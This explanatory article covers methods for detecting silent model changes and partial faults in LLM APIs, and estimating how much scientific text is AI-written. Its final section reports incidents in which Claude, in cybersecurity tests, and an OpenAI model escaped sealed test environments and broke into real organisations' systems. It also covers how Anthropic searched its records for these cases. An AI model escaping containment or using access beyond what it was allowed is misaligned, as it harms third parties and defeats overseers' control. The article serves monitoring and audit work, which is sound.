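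Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or about 0.86 a year per endpoint. Fireworks had nine on 14 endpoints, and OpenAI had none on 19. All but three of the suspected changes involved openly published models, which users might expect to stay the same. At least one change was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

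No provider confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of them about suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 12-standard-deviation rule makes it unlikely that ordinary fluctuations caused most of the alarms, but nobody knows how many alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed.

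### A cheaper detector that needs only text

Many services don't return log probabilities. The B3IT detector, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the first token of each answer. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally probable.

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. If one token is much more probable than the others, a small change to the model leaves the answer the same. If two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between requests can produce either one, and a small change to the model can make it choose the same one every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect with a prompt where one token is much more probable, and extremely easy to detect with a prompt where the top tokens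 are exactly tied.

The method has the following steps:

1. Send many very short random prompts to the service, three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep five that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each token normally appears.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the token frequencies with the recorded ones.

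The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one of them, the distance is 0.5.

On a benchmark of small changes to published models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Gao and colleagues' kernel test reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Log-probability tracking cost about 14 cents a year in separate tests of that method.

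Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. This happened on eight endpoints. One change matched a public log in which the provider, Together AI, recorded redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, newer one. Two others may be related to another redirection in the same log. The remaining five have no public explanation.

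### Fixed probes and faults that affect only some requests

Chauvin and colleagues cite the Claude faults as a reason to monitor services, but neither of their alarm rules would have detected 0.8% misrouting. Averaging 24 responses dilutes the effect of the few abnormal ones. At a share of 0.8%, the misrouted responses would have to differ from normal ones by 125 in log probability to raise the average difference to 1.0, which is far more than is realistic. For B3IT, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests can change the true distance by at most 0.008.

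The worst hour would have been just as hard to detect, because hourly tracking sends only one probe per hour and B3IT's rule ignores changes that last less than four days.

The individual responses might still contain evidence of the fault. If misrouting is random, about 0.8% of the probes will reach a wrong server. A 95% chance of at least one misrouted response requires about 370 probes, or more than two weeks of hourly checks. Four months of checks would produce about 23 misrouted responses. An analyst could detect them by looking for individual responses far outside the usual range, as *API-TAIL* does with improbable answers, but only if the wrong servers respond to "x" in a clearly different way.

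Sticky routing makes it important to spread probes over many sessions. Suppose the first request determines the server for a whole session. An auditor who sends 500 probes in one session has a 99.2% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Sending each probe in a separate session reduces that chance to about 2%.

More repetitions cannot reveal a fault that depends on a condition the probes never meet.

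| What determines which requests fail | Example | When fixed probes can reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Random misrouting | With hundreds of probes in separate sessions, if the faulty servers respond differently to them |
| Platform | A fault on Anthropic's own service but not on Vertex AI | If the auditor sends probes through the affected platform |
| State of the conversation | Reasoning lost after an idle hour | If the probes recreate that state |
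| Content of the prompt | A security flaw triggered by a certain phrase | If a probe contains the phrase |

A company could also recognise fixed probes and answer them with the original model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this possible but risky for the company, because it could produce inconsistencies that others might discover. Prompts from real use are harder to recognise and cover more conditions, but most occur only once, so the auditor needs a reference model to know what a normal answer would be.

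### Estimating how much text AI has written

Researchers have applied the mixture model on a large scale to estimate how much scientific writing comes from AI. They can collect samples of both components, human text from before language models were in common use and AI text that they generate themselves. Liang and colleagues' method, which produced the estimates for peer reviews, has the following steps:

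1. For each word t in a chosen vocabulary, measure the probability h(t) that it appears in a human-written sentence and the probability a(t) that it appears in an AI-generated one.
2. For each sentence under examination, calculate how much more probable it is under the AI distribution than under the human one. This ratio, r, is the product of a(t)/h(t) over the words that appear and (1 − a(t))/(1 − h(t)) over the words that don't.
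3. Find the share π that maximises the average of log[(1 − π) + πr] over all the sentences.

Suppose the vocabulary has a single word, which appears in 1% of human sentences and 21% of AI sentences. The ratio of AI to human probability is 21 for a sentence with the word and about 0.8 for one without it. Raising π, the estimated AI share, improves the fit to sentences with the word and worsens the fit to those without it. If 1.2% of sentences contain the word, the best fit is at π = 1%, which is the correct share.

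If both distributions are known and they differ, only one share fits the data. The analyst doesn't need to assume irreducibility, because they know how much normal-looking text the AI component contains. They can also set an upper limit on the share, which no distribution-free method can do when the anomalies are unknown.

More text also makes small shares easier to estimate. The sampling error is about 0.5 percentage points with the single word and 10,000 sentences, and about 0.05 points with a million sentences. Using many words reduces it further. But more text does not correct the error caused by a wrong AI or human distribution. This can happen if authors use a different model from the one that produced the AI sample or give it different instructions, or if the human sample comes from people who write differently.

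### A test on texts from before ChatGPT

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured the error caused by a mismatched human baseline. They applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, when the true share of AI-written text should have been close to zero.

The researchers divided the articles into 234 groups by country and field, combining related countries and fields. They took up to 2,000 of each group's 2020 abstracts and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. They first pooled all the groups into one human baseline and one AI baseline, then estimated the share for each group's 2021 abstracts. The table gives average estimates with the pooled baselines.

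| Abstracts from 2021 | Share falsely attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| All groups with enough articles | 4.4% |
| Russia | 0% to 1% |
| United States | 9% |
| Mathematical sciences | Below 1% |
| Physical sciences | Below 1% |
| Economics and management | 17% |
| Arts, humanities and education | 17% |

The method misclassified ordinary differences in style as AI use. The word "notably", for example, was about 60 times as common in the rewritten abstracts as in the originals, but the ratio varied widely between groups. For most of the 20 words most typical of AI, the ratio varied between groups much more than it would by chance.

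Wu and Yao then gave each group its own human and AI baselines. The standard deviation of the estimates across groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points, but the average stayed at about 4% to 5%. When they instead removed the differences between groups by shuffling the abstracts randomly among them, the average was still about 3.5%. Differences between groups therefore don't explain most of the average error.

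Wu and Yao attribute the remainder to chance overlap between human wording and words typical of AI. This explanation is incomplete because the human baseline already includes how often people use those words. If human sentences followed the model exactly, r would average 1 and the estimate would be close to zero, no matter how many AI-like words people used. The method treats the words in a sentence as independent, but related words tend to occur together. Some human sentences therefore contain more AI-like words than the model predicts, which can raise the estimate. Writing may also have changed between 2020 and 2021.

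Wu and Yao's confidence intervals allow only for sampling error, so they don't include these errors. A false share of 4.4% would hide a true share of 1% and could also make a group with no AI-written text appear to use AI heavily.

In abstracts from 2025, the pooled baselines gave higher estimates than the group-specific baselines for the United States, the United Kingdom and other mainly English-speaking countries, and lower ones for Russia, Brazil and Japan. Nobody knows the true shares for 2025. An analyst can run the same test on older texts before trusting an estimate for new ones. For an AI service, the equivalent test is to compare two samples from a period when the service was known to work normally and check what anomalous share the method estimates.

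### How Anthropic found its models' intrusions

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. The search began two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

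In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search the records quickly, and that the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is only limited evidence that the search would have found unknown incidents, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

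As Anthropic describes them, these searches did not use a baseline comparison. The company knew it was looking for intrusions into real systems, which required internet access, so it could discard most of the records without a description of normal behaviour.

A baseline comparison would have had difficulty detecting such rare events. The six runs in the first search were about one in 23,500 of the runs searched. Even if all six had scored higher than every normal run, Anthropic would have needed at least 235,000 trusted runs for calibration to flag them with conformal p-values at a false discovery rate of 10%, which is more runs than it was searching.
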